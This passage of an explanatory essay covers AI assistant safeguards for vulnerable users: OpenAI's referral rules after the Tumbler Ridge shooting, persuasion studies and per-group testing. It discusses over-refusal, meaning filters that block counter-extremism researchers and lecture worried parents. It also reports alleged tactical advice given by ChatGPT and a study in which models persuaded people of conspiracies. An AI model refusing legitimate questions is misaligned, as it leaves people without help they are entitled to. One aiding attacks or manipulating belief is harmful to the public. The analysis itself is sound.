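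Detecting minors is still much easier than detecting attackers, because there are far more minors. Suppose a tenth of 100 million users were under 18 and the model wrongly restricted 5% of adults (both figures are invented). If it missed 12% of minors, the restricted version would have 8.8 million minors and 4.5 million adults, so about two thirds of its users would belong there. But 1.2 million minors would be using the adult version, which is a good reason to make that version safe too.

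OpenAI may also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, though the parents can't read the conversations. Its earlier plan, *Building towards age prediction*, mentioned possibly involving the police in rare cases.

In May, OpenAI began offering adults a voluntary version, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user nominates another adult, who must accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team reviews the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message with the general reason but no transcript.

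This arrangement avoids much of the usual objection to targeting, because people choose it while they are well and can withdraw at any time. It will miss people who never set it up, including those with nobody to nominate, who may need it most. It also covers only self-harm, and few people considering an attack would nominate a friend to be warned.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a start-up that directs users to crisis support when a company flags them as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. According to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), ThroughLine is exploring a similar service for violent extremism. In December 2025, Anthropic also announced large reductions in Claude's sycophancy, a change that applies to all users and doesn't require judging who is vulnerable.

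### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral at the time because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required in the evidence it had. After the user's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account and reported it to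 the police.

The people suing OpenAI dispute part of this version of events. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit that the company's leadership refused this advice and that "one telephone call" could have prevented the deaths (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these allegations.

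The two versions of events point to different remedies. If the plaintiffs are right, the software and the reviewers did their jobs, and the failure came afterwards, in the rules or in the decision to overrule the reviewers. If OpenAI's version is complete, the conversations on the first account did not contain enough evidence of a planned attack, so the company needed either more information or a lower threshold.

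OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider one, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

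Some of these changes seem to predate the shooting. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after it, dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". The letter does not mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the older rules. Such a review would be an obvious step whenever a company lowers its threshold, and it would take much less work than scanning everyone again.

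The case also shows how little a ban can achieve. Van Rootselaar lost one account and used another, which presumably began without the history that had alarmed the reviewers. A ban may stop an assistant from helping someone for a while, but it can also remove the company's best source of information about a person it considers dangerous. If a company bans someone for planning violence, it should at least decide explicitly whether anyone else needs to know.

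What ChatGPT told her remains unclear. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that *Mother Jones* published what it said were extracts from the conversations, including tactical advice about mass killings, but did not disclose its sources. OpenAI is trying to keep thousands of messages sealed, McIntyre reports. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether a careful reviewer should have foreseen the attack.

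In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

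A therapist has met each of a few dozen patients, while OpenAI knows its hundreds of millions of users mainly through text. If courts made companies pay for every missed attacker but not for mistaken reports, companies would have a strong incentive to report many more people, most of them harmless. If companies had no duty to report, others would bear most of the harm from their silence.

One terrible case is not enough to set the threshold for reporting users to the police, because it shows the harm of a missed warning but not how many warnings would be false. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts (an invented figure) that meet OpenAI's new criteria belongs to someone who would otherwise commit a mass shooting. Many people would accept 999 unnecessary visits from a trained officer to prevent the shooting, but they might not if some of those visits ended in armed raids or forced treatment. The right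 threshold therefore depends on both how accurate the reports are and how the police respond to them.

### Arguing with people instead of shutting them out

A ban or a flat refusal ends a conversation that might have changed someone's mind. The best-known evidence that an assistant can change minds comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory over three rounds of messages or discussed an unrelated subject.

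The arguments reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the people who received them no longer leaned toward believing the theory. Most still did, since a 20% reduction takes someone from, for example, 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The arguments also reduced belief among people who considered it important to their identity.

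Later experiments by members of the same team supported and helped explain the result. *Just the facts* (2025) found that the conversations lost their effect when the model could not use facts and evidence. Another 2025 study found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Both results suggest that the content of the arguments matters more than any special trust in machines.

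But the same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model told to argue for a theory increased belief in it about as much as a model told to argue against it reduced belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting false theories. Requiring assistants to be accurate with every user therefore seems to preserve most of the benefit and remove much of the danger.

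These studies don't show that an assistant can talk a violent extremist out of an attack. Believing that the moon landing was fake is very different from wanting to kill people, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A committed neo-Nazi could close the app or switch to a chatbot that agrees with him. The results are more relevant to someone who is curious or aggrieved and has heard that a secret group is to blame. In ISD's tests, mainstream assistants were most likely to agree uncritically with this kind of user, so they have room to improve with the people they have the best chance of persuading.

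There is some evidence that even former fighters will talk to a chatbot. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a chatbot named Aldous that the company Mythos Labs offers to former terrorists. 80% of participants chose to use the chatbot even though they knew the programme's administrators would see everything they wrote. One former Islamic State fighter described chatting with it "as if he were my friend". These are the company's own results, and they measure willingness to talk, not a change in beliefs. People in a supervised programme may also feel they should cooperate.

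Another approach is to warn users about the assistant's replies without changing them. After two weeks with the Safety Nudges extension, nearly all of Elangovan and colleagues' participants reported greater awareness of the potential harms of AI, but the researchers found that awareness alone did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. The study had no separate control group, and its 45 participants, who each used chatbots for at least an hour a day, can't represent everyone. Still, it gives little reason to expect warning labels to substitute for improving the assistant itself.

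Warnings can also lose their effect through overuse. When two replies in five carry a label, most users will probably stop reading the labels, including the one that matters. A person who is becoming delusional may find warnings especially hard to use, because he would have to doubt what he has come to trust.

### Privacy, stigma and legitimate questions

A targeted safeguard intervenes with only a few people, but the company has to scan everyone's conversations to find them. People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and crimes partly because the conversations seem private. If they learn that an employee might read a message and call the police, some will stop asking for help. These may include people who are horrified by their own violent thoughts, who especially should be able to talk about them.

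The least intrusive design would keep most decisions inside the conversation. An assistant can challenge a hateful claim or offer a helpline without creating a permanent record that the user is "at risk". A stored label does more damage because it can leak, outlast the mood that caused it, or influence how the assistant responds to an unrelated question months later.

Stigma is a particular danger when companies treat mental illness as a sign of extremism. Depression is a poor predictor of extremism, so flagging depressed people would mostly insult them and give them a reason to hide their symptoms from an AI assistant that might otherwise direct them to a doctor.

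False alarms aren't spread evenly across users either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 of an assistant's users are journalists, students, researchers and content moderators who often ask about extremist groups, and that a detector wrongly flags 20% of them. That is 20,000 people, twice the number of people of concern in the earlier example. The detector could still have 99.9% specificity overall, because these users are such a small share of the total. Muslims who ask about jihad for religious reasons could also be wrongly flagged at a high rate.

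Even a mild response can do harm if it discourages questions about extreme content. A teacher who asks why a recruitment video appeals to boys needs a specific answer, and so does a mother who has found such a video on her son's phone. If the assistant gives them a lecture and a helpline number, they will learn less about how to help these boys. The assistant can usually explain to anyone how propaganda works, while refusing to write new propaganda or plan an attack.

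### Testing each kind of user separately

An average score can hide the failures that matter most. An assistant might reinforce delusions in 20% of its conversations with people who are losing touch with reality and never fail anyone else. If those people account for 0.1% of conversations, the overall failure rate is 0.02%, or one conversation in 5,000. A developer who saw only the overall rate would probably release the assistant.

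Errors can also be concentrated among people at no risk. A new filter that blocks only 1% of all questions about violence could still block half of those from counter-extremism researchers. Developers should therefore report both harmful help and needless refusals for each type of user.

The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, which Jankowicz covered on its release, tests how AI chatbots respond to users who may be vulnerable to violent extremism. Windeler and Rice describe the method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The developers write opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, and a panel that includes practitioners who work with people leaving extremist movements checks whether the messages are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with each chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation.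 The developers compare AI judges' scores with experts' scores and treat the experts' as authoritative.

Testing assistants with long conversations is an important improvement on single questions, because in several earlier tests their replies got worse as the exchange went on. But how realistic a simulated user is depends on the people who design it. Tests of vulnerable users also need matched conversations with ordinary users, to show whether an assistant can tell the two apart or treats a history student with the same suspicion as a simulated recruit.

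Each type of user needs a separate, sufficiently large test. If an assistant passes all of 300 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which might be unacceptable for users in a delusional crisis. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and would have to repeat the test for users with mania, angry teenagers and people who already support violence. Simulated users make tests of this size practical, but the tests can't cover types of user the designers didn't think to include.
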